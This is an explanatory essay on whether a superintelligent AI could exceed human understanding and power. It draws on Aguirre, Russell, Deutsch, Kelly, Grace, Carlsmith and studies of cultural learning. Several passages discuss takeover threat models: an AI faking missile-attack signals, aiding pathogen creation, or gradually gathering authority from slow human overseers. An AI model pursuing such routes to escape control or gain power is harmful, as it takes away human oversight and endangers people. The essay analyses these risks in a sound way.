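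He concludes that none of these arrangements is completely satisfactory. He thinks the alignment methods that engineers can test today are the least likely to work on an AI that far above people, and many of the researchers who develop them may have a more modest AI in mind. He suggests that the full problem may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that solving it really well would require solving all the other problems of philosophy. He doesn't think this makes it hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly.

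Unlike his ants, which can only ask for particular things such as bridges and dead anteaters, people can ask for good health by whatever means work. Patients agree to general anaesthetics although even anaesthetists can't fully explain how these drugs cause unconsciousness. People instructing a superintelligence could similarly permit its version of the antifungal, so the middle memoirs are less worrying for humans than for ants.

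But a broad instruction leaves the machine to decide what the words cover. Suppose it can copy a dying woman's mind into a computer. Doctors with identical training would disagree about whether this had restored her to health, and no record of what patients usually ask for would settle the question. The last two memoirs are about cases like this, and they apply to people almost as well as to ants.

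### Nuclear weapons and prime numbers

Stuart Russell told NDTV that chimpanzees could not grasp how humans might make them extinct, for example with nuclear weapons, which they can't comprehend at all. He was warning that people might likewise not understand the risk from a superintelligence until it was too late.

Chimpanzees, though, are in much more danger from people who clear forests and hunt for meat than from nuclear weapons, and they can see those threats coming. In the same interview, Russell went on to give easily understood examples of how AI might cause a catastrophe. An AI system might take over the internet, fake the signs of a missile attack to start a nuclear war, help a sect make a pathogen, or control an army of robots. These dangers don't depend on the incomprehension claim. The claim does add a warning that any list of dangers written by humans may leave out the one that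 matters. That is hard to dispute, but it is also hard to prepare for a danger that isn't on the list.

Geoffrey Hinton made a similar point about knowledge with a comparison to rats, which will never understand prime numbers. In the same panel discussion at the Starmus festival, according to ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), he added that if a vastly superior AI told people something was true, they had better believe it. The linguist Noam Chomsky, whom Hinton criticised in that discussion for not revising his views on language models, has used almost the same example for decades. In Chomsky's version, a rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered fork.

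Steven Pinker, who was on the panel, agreed that people had underestimated large language models. But according to Infobae's *Geoffrey Hinton advierte sobre el futuro* (2026), he insisted that their usefulness would depend on whether they gave correct answers that people could check.

Prime numbers are also a good example for Pinker. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1, a 21-digit number, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Cole reportedly said that finding these factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anybody who can do long multiplication can check them in an afternoon. So a person who can't find an answer may still be able to confirm it, whereas a rat can do neither because it doesn't understand the question.

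People can check a claim without understanding why it is true. In 2016 three computer scientists published a proof about Pythagorean triples (whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5 that fit the sides of a right-angled triangle) that took up about 200 terabytes, far too much for anyone to read. People trust it because a simple program can check every step, but checking the steps gives them little idea why the result is true. Many other important claims have no proof at all. If a machine recommends a peace treaty, people can check the facts behind the recommendation, but they have to sign the treaty and wait to find out whether it keeps the peace.

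Hinton thinks people may also lose some of the understanding of AI systems they have now. According to ABC Color, he expects the systems to adopt more efficient languages that humans can't understand, and he told the festival that he didn't think much time was left to intervene while people still understood them. He also thinks it more than likely that within a decade some systems will do practically any intellectual task much better than people. That would make them superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but it wouldn't by itself put people in the rat's position, because a machine could be much better than every barrister, chemist and general at their work and still be able to explain to them what it was doing.

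### Fifty working days in one

Aguirre asks readers to imagine being a newly made artificial general intelligence that wants to carry out the will of its creator, a potted fern. The fern may have left some detailed notes, and it will answer one question a week. The machine has to make most decisions by itself, so the fern is hardly in control, even though the machine is trying to obey it.

His other example replaces the fern with a chief executive. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises it in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*, and calls it quite persuasive. The executive is an ordinary human who runs at one fiftieth of his company's speed. If the staff had to wait for him to make every decision, almost nothing would get done, so they find well-meaning ways to work around him and gradually transfer his authority to themselves.

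At fifty times human speed, one human working day is fifty of the machine's. If the company also works through the night, as computers can, the executive misses a great deal whenever he stops:

| What the executive does | Time on his clock | Work the company gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a memo | 10 minutes | More than 8 hours |
| Works a normal day | 8 hours | 50 eight-hour days |
| Sleeps | 8 hours | Ten 40-hour weeks |
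| Takes the weekend off | 64 hours | 400 eight-hour days, or about a year and a half |
| Goes away for a fortnight | 336 hours | 2,100 eight-hour days, or about eight years |

A contract that arrives just after he has gone to bed waits ten working weeks for his signature. Even someone loyal to him could suggest that he sign a general authorisation in advance. The fern is even worse off, because the week between two answers would last almost a year for a machine at this speed.

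People sometimes keep control of organisations that act faster than they do. Shareholders may meet only once a year, yet they can dismiss a board of directors. But they rely on auditors and courts, which work at about the same speed as the company. Humans supervising a machine fifty times faster than themselves might need other machines to audit it, and would then have to decide how far to trust those machines.

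The speed argument also runs into the limit that MIRI's researchers concede, which is that thinking isn't all that takes time. Kevin Kelly has a word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress: "thinkism". Cells grow at their own pace, Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out, and physicists who were a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project and waiting takes up the rest, then thinking fifty times faster makes the whole project faster by a factor of

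1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/50)

Suppose developing a new drug takes four years of thinking and six years of growing cells and following patients. Then *p* is 0.4, and the project goes only about 1.6 times faster, so it still takes just over six years. A mathematical project that is 99% thinking would go more than 33 times faster. A machine that relied on speed would therefore get far ahead of people in mathematics and software, but much less far ahead in medicine, unless it also found ways to need fewer experiments.

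*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* reaches a similar view by considering a room, taken from a Japanese cartoon, where time passes faster than outside. People would get surprisingly little from such a room, partly because they would suffer badly in it and partly because of the limit the formula describes. The essay argues that most of these disadvantages would not apply to an AI, or that engineers could reduce them, so an AI could make good use of the extra time.

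Speed doesn't make something impossible to understand, though. If the company stopped for long enough and sent the executive all its memos, he could work out what it had been doing by reading them. A snail that thought fifty times faster still wouldn't understand what a patio was. The table supports the claim that humans could lose control to a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether they could understand one.

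Besides speed, Aguirre's paper *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power* refers to differences in complexity and depth of thought, which are harder to quantify. For meaningful human control, it requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Someone could have the last four abilities without the first, just as a person who doesn't understand wiring can still switch off the electricity at home if something warns them to.

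Some writers overlook this distinction. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects many warnings, including the claim that "We would not understand them, because by definition, they are smarter than us", and that people therefore could not control them. Neither inference is reliable. Students every year understand proofs by Carl Friedrich Gauss without being as clever as he was.

### Whether there is a ladder at all

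Kelly thinks it is wrong to picture humans as "above" snails. He compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below reptiles and reptiles below mammals. Biologists now draw the tree of life as a disc, with the earliest organisms at the centre and every living species on the rim, because snails and bacteria have been evolving for as long as people have. Kelly argues that intelligence, similarly, consists of many separate abilities, so there is no correct order in which to rank a parrot, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla. A squirrel, for example, remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, better than any human can.

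He adds that engineers always face trade-offs. He argues that a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist, so no single machine will be better than people at everything.

His facts are right and matter for how people talk about AI, but the second argument proves less than it seems to. Trade-offs apply to designs of a similar size and cost. A lorry carries more than a bicycle and also goes faster, because it uses far more steel and fuel. A general system can also hand a job over to a specialised one, as an accountant does when she uses a calculator.

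Being ahead also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, as Russell's reply to Kelly about chimpanzees' memory showed. A gardener is ahead of a snail in every ability that affects who controls the garden. The snail can follow a slime trail that she would never notice, but this doesn't help it control the garden.

An AI might not need to surpass people in all of those abilities to be dangerous. Conitzer describes a system that is vastly better than people on a few dimensions, perhaps engineering and sheer scale, and worse on others. It might never produce a new scientific theory or manage to keep itself running for more than a year, and still release an organism that kills everybody. He finds this more realistic than an AI that is slightly better than people at everything. This possibility is frightening, but it is unlike the snail's situation, because there is no area of policy or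 science where a snail's opinion would be worth having.

Kelly also asks why human intelligence could not already be close to the maximum. Temperature, space and speed all have limits, he says, so intelligence probably has one too. It may well have, but that limit could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is about 200 million times walking pace. Conitzer considers whether AI might go only a little further than people, understanding every subject about as well as a very talented person might understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute to decisions, with a lot of help. But he sees no good reason to expect AI to stop there, given how recently humans appeared.

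Kelly expects a great variety of artificial minds rather than a ladder of intelligence, and thinks their main value will be that they are alien. He means this to be reassuring, but an alien mind might be harder to understand than one that was simply cleverer. Someone who rejects the ladder can no longer say that AI will be "as far above" people as people are above snails, but can still claim that people would be unable to understand it.

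### Deutsch's argument that there is no second gap

The physicist David Deutsch denies that people could ever be in the snail's position. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand.

Part of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A person with enough paper can do the same, very slowly, so machines can't do any kind of thinking that people can't. Deutsch also thinks people can find and understand the explanation of anything that has one, and that saying only a higher sort of mind could do so is much like believing in the supernatural. He accepts that machines may have more speed and memory, but people can use machines to make up the difference.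 On this view, humans differ from snails in being able to explain things, an ability a superintelligence would share with humans.

One weakness of the first part is that a person can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Suppose a language model has a trillion weights (the numbers that engineers adjust during training) and does one multiplication with each to produce a word. A person who did a multiplication every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than 300,000 years to work out that word, and would probably have no idea why it was that word and not another. Kelly makes a related point about time, although he is arguing against superintelligence. He says that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores how long they take, and that in real life the time can decide whether somebody survives.

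The second part is harder to answer. Conitzer doubts that anyone can be confident that humans can learn everything important. He cites quantum physics, which people still find very hard to grasp intuitively after a century. That isn't very strong evidence, because physicists can predict and explain quantum behavior even if they can't picture it, and they use the theory to design lasers and computer chips. Rats have no such partial success with prime numbers. Still, a century is a short time, and people can't list explanations they are unable to understand, so Deutsch's claim would look much the same to them if it were false.

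The role of language in human intelligence supports his view. Humans have more capable brains than other animals and are also the only species with complex language, so comparisons with other animals mix the effects of the two. People might be only moderately cleverer than other apes and owe most of the visible gap to being able to tell each other things. If so, the gap came largely from acquiring language, and AI can't get ahead of people in the same way because they already have it. AI might then produce geniuses but nothing that people would find incomprehensible. Children who grew up without human company don't seem to have solved problems much better than animals, which fits this idea, although they had usually suffered severe neglect as well.

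One reply is that language is itself a product of intelligence. A chimpanzee lacks more than the words for calculus. Another is that language may not be the last step of its kind. People have to put what they know into sentences, and a listener recovers only part of it. Machines might copy whole skills to one another, and perhaps merge what two of them have learned. Nobody knows whether that would just be faster conversation or something with no human equivalent.

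Even if Deutsch is right, understanding may arrive too late to be useful. In March 2016, in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a sound 37th move that expert commentators thought might be a mistake. Professionals later studied moves like it and learned to play them, as Deutsch would expect, but by then Lee had lost.

Humans could also fall further behind over time. Learning is much quicker than discovery, so human experts might absorb ten years' worth of human research in a year. If a machine did fifty years' worth in the same time, they would fall another forty years behind every year. They could divide the subject among themselves, as scientists already do, but the machine could also divide up its work. Even if someone with enough time could understand each result, people would still not know what the machine could do at any given moment.

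### What AI could do by 2026

In the first half of 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that was about 60 years old. According to Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the model came up with the main logical breakthrough, and leading mathematicians then verified it. The problem, number 1196 on a list of questions connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns primitive sets, collections of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Language models had solved many similarly old problems in the preceding months.

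People have quickly lost their lead in mathematics. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 got fewer than a third of two-digit multiplications right, which would be a poor score for a twelve-year-old. Within about six years, its successors were supplying ideas that professional mathematicians had missed. In March 2025, Aguirre listed originality among the abilities in which AI lagged, along with planning, self-awareness and the ability to keep learning. About a year later, the Erdős result cast doubt on whether originality still belonged on that list, at least in mathematics.

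The same thing has happened to tests that researchers designed to show what people do better. The ARC challenge, which Nautilus calls the most famous test of this type, began in 2019 as a set of coloured-grid puzzles that were easy for most people and very hard for AI systems. Its designers have since written harder versions because AI systems became good at the earlier ones.

AI progress has been uneven. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues built a test that compares models with a theoretically perfect system rather than with humans. Such a system would find every rule that exists and predict whatever is predictable. The test draws on the mathematical theory of randomness, in which a sequence such as 01010101 has a short rule behind it and a typical series of coin tosses has none. Zenil's team tested how well leading models could extract the rule from data, work backwards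 from a result to the process that produced it, and continue short sequences. Nautilus reports that some newer models did worse than older ones. Companies release models faster than journals publish papers, so the results may not apply to the newest systems, but they show that a model can improve at one thing and get worse at another.

As of 2026, people also still do most physical work in unfamiliar places, such as rewiring an old house. In the Erdős case, a person chose the question, and people judged the answer correct. How long people will keep these jobs is uncertain.

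These results fit poorly with Kelly's 2017 view that AI was not improving exponentially and that engineers would build mostly narrow minds for specific jobs. The chatbot that helped Price, for example, can also translate a letter or plan a holiday. But Zenil's findings support Kelly's view that intelligence has many parts, which don't all improve together. The evidence fits Deutsch's view better than Kelly's or that of people who expect a gap like the one between humans and snails, because human mathematicians could follow the machine's idea in the Erdős result once they saw it.

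### Why test scores can't show a gap of that size

If snails could write a test, it would cover finding lettuces, avoiding dry ground and pulling back into a shell. A human might get full marks, or lose a few for a poor sense of smell. Either way, the snails would not learn that humans can build patios and aeroplanes or draw up contracts, because the test would not cover those abilities.

Human tests of AI have the same defect. If the best expert scores 90% and a machine scores 99%, the machine might be slightly better than the expert or far better, since nobody can score more than 100%. Harder questions let a test measure higher levels of ability, but the examiners still have to understand the questions and recognise correct answers. Mathematicians accepted the solution to the Erdős problem because they could check it. If a model had produced a result that no human could follow or test,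 they would probably have counted it as a mistake.

Chess ratings avoid the ceiling, because they depend on who beats whom. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should take a share of the points equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A player rated 800 points higher therefore scores about 99 points in every 100 games. With a long enough chain of players, each somewhat better than the last, ratings could in principle measure an enormous gap. But the gap would be in winning at chess, and the loser would still know the rules and see the checkmate. How far a rating can rise also depends on the game, since even a perfect player can only draw with a careful eight-year-old at noughts and crosses.

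Counting neurons doesn't help much either. A pond snail has roughly 20,000 and a human about 86 billion, around four million times as many. A machine as far above humans by this measure would need the equivalent of more than 300 quadrillion. But an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human and is not considered three times as intelligent. Zenil's test has an upper limit, a system that never misses a pattern, but reaching that limit would not show whether people could understand what the system did next.

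People could still get some evidence of such a gap from results. Suppose that for a few years an AI kept producing medicines that worked, engines that ran and forecasts that came true, and the best human experts couldn't explain how it had done this, even with its help and plenty of time. That would be much better evidence than any exam score, but it would come late, after people had already relied on the AI for years.

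## Whether intelligence is what gave humans their power

Critics dispute the premise that humans dominate other species because of their cognitive abilities. The premise seems plausible because physical strength doesn't explain human dominance. But critics argue that a single human mind achieves very little, and that people became powerful by pooling what they learned over thousands of years, living in large numbers and organising themselves. If they are right, a machine more intelligent than any person would not necessarily gain the position that humans hold, because intelligence alone never gave one person much power.

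Most critics think intelligence was one of several sources of human power and would have done little without the others. The strength of their objection depends on whether AI systems would lack those other sources.

### Chimpanzees and mice

Joseph Carlsmith is worried about powerful AI, but in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* he calls the argument from humans and chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet have never controlled the fate of mice beyond killing the ones they catch. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the example of elephants, which don't rule gnats and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment.

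Elephants have little reason to control gnats, and chimpanzees have little reason to control mice, which weakens both examples somewhat. The examples still rule out any simple law that the more intelligent species controls the less intelligent one. A defender of the power claim can answer that control begins only above some threshold, which humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't. That may be true, but only one species has crossed it, so we can't tell from these animals alone what the threshold is. It might be a certain level of reasoning, or language, or the habit of teaching children.

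Carlsmith also notes that one human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies. He thinks warnings about "more intelligent agents" may mislead if they leave out what culture, technology and trade contributed to human power. He doesn't conclude that AI is safe, because machines could form groups and use technology too.

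### Explorers who starved

In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mostly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd asks why they couldn't find enough food in a region where the Central Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years. Holmes (2016), in an article about the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work called *The Secret of Our Success*, reports that the men were mostly young and healthy, and that the Inuit name for a nearby bay was Uqsuqtuuq, "lots of fat".

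Henrich emphasizes the case of Robert Burke and William Wills, who crossed Australia and died on the way back in 1861. In his lecture *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), he describes how they got stuck at Cooper's Creek, where they could neither hunt nor fish well enough to live. They saw local people making bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern, and ate it too. But nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and Aboriginal cooks ground, leached and heated it to make it safe. Henrich says any local teenager could have done everything the explorers failed to do. A review of Henrich's book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2018), points out that their companion John King survived only because he made successful contact with local people.

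Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) conclude in *The cultural niche* that humans may be smarter than other animals, but no human is nearly smart enough to learn alone everything needed to survive in even one habitat. People rely on cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique built up over generations. Each generation copies the practices of people who seem healthy and successful, without needing to understand why those practices work, and makes a few changes, some of which the next generation keeps.

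Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows how copying tradition can work better than individual intelligence. People make it edible by leaching and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped the last steps would save some work and notice nothing wrong, but she would be less healthy than a duller neighbour who prepared the manioc exactly as her own mother had.

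The timing of human success also fits this account. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, with brains about as large as today's, but spread across most of the globe only in the last 60,000. When farming began, around 12,000 years ago, the world probably held only a few million people. It now holds more than eight billion. Skulls took on their modern rounded shape only within roughly the last 100,000 years, so the brain may have changed in ways other than size, and early humans may not have been our equals in every way. But better brains can't plausibly explain the population growth since farming began.

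Henrich thinks a group's skills depend heavily on how many people can learn from one another. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items and had lost, or never developed, bone tools, fishing and fitted clothing for cold weather. Across the strait, people in Victoria had nearly all the same tools and hundreds more. Henrich considers inborn differences an unlikely explanation and argues that skills slowly disappeared because too few people were left to learn from. Some archaeologists disagree and think Tasmanians may have stopped fishing because seals and shellfish gave them more food for less effort.

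Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna looked for the same effect in a laboratory, where differences in diet couldn't explain the results. They asked a hundred people to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software. Each participant then wrote up to two pages of advice for the next generation. Some people could see the work and advice of one predecessor, and others of five. By the tenth generation, everyone who had five predecessors to learn from was better at the task than everyone who had one. In another experiment, which began with experts, skill declined over the generations, but more slowly when people could learn from five predecessors.

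The lost explorers are weaker evidence than they seem. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes them as starving "in the middle of endless plenty", but the Inuit around Franklin's ships lived in small, scattered bands, and more than a hundred extra people might have starved there even with Inuit skills. Intelligence also helps people acquire a culture. Dogs spent their whole lives in Inuit camps without learning to build a snow house. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two years in the region where Franklin's ships were lost, half a century after Franklin. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) reports that Amundsen credited his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911 to what he had learned from Inuit in the Arctic, above all about what to eat.

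### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans owe their success to learning from others, they should be unusually good at it from an early age. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving the same tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees lived in African sanctuaries and the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. The researchers chose children who had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school.

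Each participant did 16 tasks over several days, for three to five hours in all. Three of the battery's six scales dealt with the physical world, with tasks such as keeping track of a reward hidden under a cup after someone had moved the cups, picking the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach food. The other three dealt with other minds. In the social learning tasks, for example, an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube, and then the participant tried.

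| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

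The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but got about twice as many of the social ones right. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about the same amount on both. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that these skills make most of the later differences possible.

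The tie hides some large differences. Chimpanzees used the stick successfully 74% of the time and children only 23%, but the children did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before touching anything. The researchers therefore acknowledge that humans may instead be better at working out hidden causes of all kinds, including other people's intentions. That explanation would be closer to general intelligence than their own hypothesis.

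The battery may also not be very sensitive. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which have much smaller brains than apes, and their scores were largely similar to those of apes. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only at spatial understanding and tool use. If the tests barely separate macaques from chimpanzees, a tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their abilities are equal. Schmitt and her colleagues add that the original tests grew out of an interest in human skills, so they may underestimate what other animals can do. The experimenters were also human, which might have helped the children, although Herrmann's team found no sign in earlier studies that this had much effect.

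Even so, a gap of 86% to 10% in social learning is hard to explain away. It also complicates the objection to the claim that intelligence gave humans their power, because copying a demonstration is a cognitive ability, and Carlsmith counts learning and communicating as part of intelligence. The study gives some reason to think that the abilities behind human power are mostly social, but no reason to think they aren't cognitive.

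### Cortés and the British in Australia

Human societies have often gained overwhelming power over others without being any more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city larger than any in Spain. There is no evidence that Spaniards were born more intelligent than the people they conquered.

Technology helped Cortés. Spanish soldiers with steel swords, armour and horses could defeat much larger forces on open ground. But he had all of these in the summer of 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men in one night. Pánfilo de Narváez's expedition to Florida is a rough test of what Spanish weapons could do without local allies. He marched inland in 1528 with about 300 men and found no lasting allies, and only four of the men reached Mexico City, eight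 years later.

The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. They took him in after the Aztecs defeated him, and tens of thousands of local soldiers fought alongside roughly a thousand Spaniards in the final siege. Smallpox also helped him. It arrived in 1520 and killed a large share of the people in the Aztec capital, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. Most of the Spaniards were immune, but the disease also killed many of Cortés's allies, so its effect on the balance of forces is hard to measure.

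Organisation is hard to separate from the other causes. Cortés had carpenters build thirteen small warships, which local porters carried in pieces over the mountains to the lake around Tenochtitlan. The ships helped cut the city off from food. The plan required European shipbuilding, thousands of people willing to carry timber for him, and a commander who could get the builders and porters to the lake at the same time.

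The British in Australia depended much less on allies, though they later recruited Aboriginal men into mounted police forces that killed many people from other groups. They landed about a thousand people at Sydney in 1788, nearly starved two years later, and survived on supplies brought by ship. In 1789 smallpox may have killed half the Aboriginal people living nearby. The British won many of the later fights with guns and horses, but they also had a state that kept sending settlers, whose sheep took over much of the grassland and water. Aboriginal Australians belonged to hundreds of separate peoples and had no government that could have organised a common defence.

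Burke and Wills were on the winning side of the British conquest of Australia, but they starved on land whose Aboriginal owners knew how to live on it. As individuals, they were less capable there than the people they met. This did not slow the surrounding colonies, which were taking thousands of square miles of such land.

These cases count against the idea that great differences in power must come from great differences in intelligence, but they aren't very reassuring about AI. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of better weapons, divisions among his opponents and a smallpox epidemic that happened to favor him. A machine might gain similar advantages with only a modest lead in intelligence over people, much smaller than the human lead over snails. Cortés also needed the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons for helping him. An AI system without an army would likewise need people to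 work for it, at least at first, and some of them might expect to benefit. The Tlaxcalans kept special privileges under Spanish rule for a long time, but they lost their independence.

### Why the cleverest people don't run everything

Within a single society, intelligence seems to bring only moderate power. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Elected politicians are apparently a little more intelligent than average, and Mensa, a club that admits only people with very high IQs, does not have major influence in the world.

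She attributes most of what people can do to the society around them. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might spend all day getting a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from overseas. If Alice moved to Bob's time, she would buy the same phone as everyone else. Someone twice as clever doesn't get technology twice as good, because each person adds almost nothing to the technology everyone shares. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century, worked on it.

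People who believe intelligence gave humans their power usually reply that humans are too alike in intelligence for comparisons between them to be useful. Grace doubts this. She notes that the best and worst chess players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while guesses at the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points. Human ability can therefore vary a lot compared with the whole range below it. But years of practice explain much of the difference between chess players, so it doesn't show that people vary as widely in intelligence as they do in chess.

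Grace also sees no reason to assume that intelligence eventually beats other advantages, such as money, friends and a good reputation. One reason might be compound growth. Suppose one investor starts with ten times as much money as another but earns 5% a year, while the other earns 10%. The second catches up after *t* years, where

10 × 1.05^*t* = 1.10^*t*

which gives *t* of about 50. A lasting advantage in skill can overcome a very large head start if nothing interrupts it. Human careers end before many such advantages can work themselves out, and heirs are often no cleverer than anybody else. A machine could keep the same skills, and the same investments, for much longer. Other people would have all that time to notice what was happening, however, and the richer investor could hire the better one.

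### What AI systems would inherit

Machines don't have to start where Alice did, which makes the cultural explanation less comforting. Today's language models learn much of humanity's shared knowledge from an enormous collection of human writing before anyone uses them. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with each other, so she thinks they may be in an even stronger position than the argument from individual intelligence suggests.

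Research on human groups gives some idea of what to look for. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* treats innovation as a product of populations, influenced by how well people are connected, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how varied their ideas and practices are. AI systems could do extremely well on the first two, because copies of a model can exchange messages all day and engineers can duplicate a trained skill exactly.

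It is more doubtful that AI copies would have the variety of a human population, because a thousand copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. They may be more like one person with a thousand times as many hours in the day than like a city. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes theoretical work in which a population's structure matters more than its size, and notes that large groups are sometimes less innovative than small ones. Companies could run different models together or give copies different jobs, but nobody yet knows how much that would make up for their common origin.

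Writing also leaves out some of what people know. Franklin's ships carried a well-stocked library, but his men didn't learn from it how to find seals under the ice. Grace mentions customs that people pick up by imitation, and factories that embody their designers' work, though no document fully explains it. A model trained on text would miss some of this. But its training text covers far more than Franklin's officers had read, including books by people who lived with seal hunters, and people can answer its questions.

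Grace thinks another limit may be more important. A clever person's power today also depends heavily on having legal rights, a bank account, a job and colleagues who trust them, and people may refuse to give AI systems any of these. If a system's work earns money for its owners and none for itself, its skill makes the owners more powerful. She concludes that AI systems with roughly human abilities would probably not destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as people imagine, although she thinks they might take power in the long run.

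Her conclusion depends on how much AI there is. She says that systems only slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. MIRI's picture of a nation of brilliant scientists working at 10,000 times normal speed is closer to the second case. So the evidence from culture is a good reason to doubt that one rather clever machine would overpower humanity by itself, but a much weaker reason to doubt that millions of connected systems could, especially if people had given them jobs throughout the economy. Carlsmith gives a separate reason for hope, which is that people can steer the development of these systems, whereas chimpanzees never steered human evolution.

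### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Some of this disagreement arises because people use "intelligence" sometimes for a set of mental skills and sometimes for the ability to get one's way. By "more intelligent", Carlsmith means better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he says he doesn't mean anything broader, such as "solving problems" or "achieving objectives". On this definition, evidence about mice, explorers and Cortés can count for or against the claim that intelligence gave humans their power.

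If intelligence means the ability to get one's way, then the more intelligent party decides what happens by definition. The open question is whether anybody will build a machine with that ability. Mathematics medals and test scores don't show whether a machine has it, because they measure skill at solving set problems.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for intelligence helps distinguish intelligence from power. It adds up how well an agent would do in every computable environment. Power is more like one term in that sum, the agent's success in its actual environment, with the resources and opponents it has there. A brilliant prisoner might have a high total and still be unable to open her cell door.

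The forum essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* shows how an argument can shift from one meaning of intelligence to the other. It defines intelligence as "whatever quantity that allows you to choose what happens", even against active opposition. It then argues that building an AI more intelligent than all humans is the same as giving up control, and that "there are no extra argument steps necessary". This is correct given the definition, but readers learn nothing from it about any machine that a company might build.

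A few lines later, the essay says that children have generally been smarter than their parents. Here "smarter" has to mean something like doing better on tests. The essay defines intelligence as whatever lets somebody choose what happens, and by that definition smarter children would already have been deciding what happened in the family, which they generally haven't. The essay also says the smartest people are probably not in charge today because old people hold on to power. But by the same definition, the people in charge must be the most intelligent.

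Its main example also concerns skill. In the video game Dota 2, the essay says, ratings go up to about 14,000, an average player has somewhat over 2,000, and every extra 1,500 points multiplies the odds of winning by about three. A top player is eight such steps above one rated 2,000, which gives odds of

3^8 = 6,561 to 1

The essay concludes that a machine only slightly but consistently better than people at making decisions would take all their power. But Dota 2 gives both teams the same number of players and the same starting resources so that skill decides the result, and conflicts outside games rarely start that way. In 2019 an OpenAI program beat the reigning world champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, but winning gave it no additional power over their lives.

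The essay might still be right about a machine that was better than people at everything, including persuasion, planning and making money. Those skills are much closer to power than skill at Dota 2 is, but the dispute is about how close they are, and the definition obscures this.

Critics of the power claim can make the same mistake in the other direction. A 2026 Common Dreams opinion piece argues that centuries of conquest and business have taught people to hear "smart" as "good at extraction", so they imagine a superintelligence as a faster corporate boardroom. That is a fair criticism of the second meaning of the word. But the piece also proposes that an intelligence genuinely greater than ours would have to surpass people in restraint and generosity. It admits that nothing guarantees machines will have these qualities, and a very skilled machine without them would be just as dangerous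 if people refused to call it intelligent.

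## What humans have and have not controlled among snails and other animals

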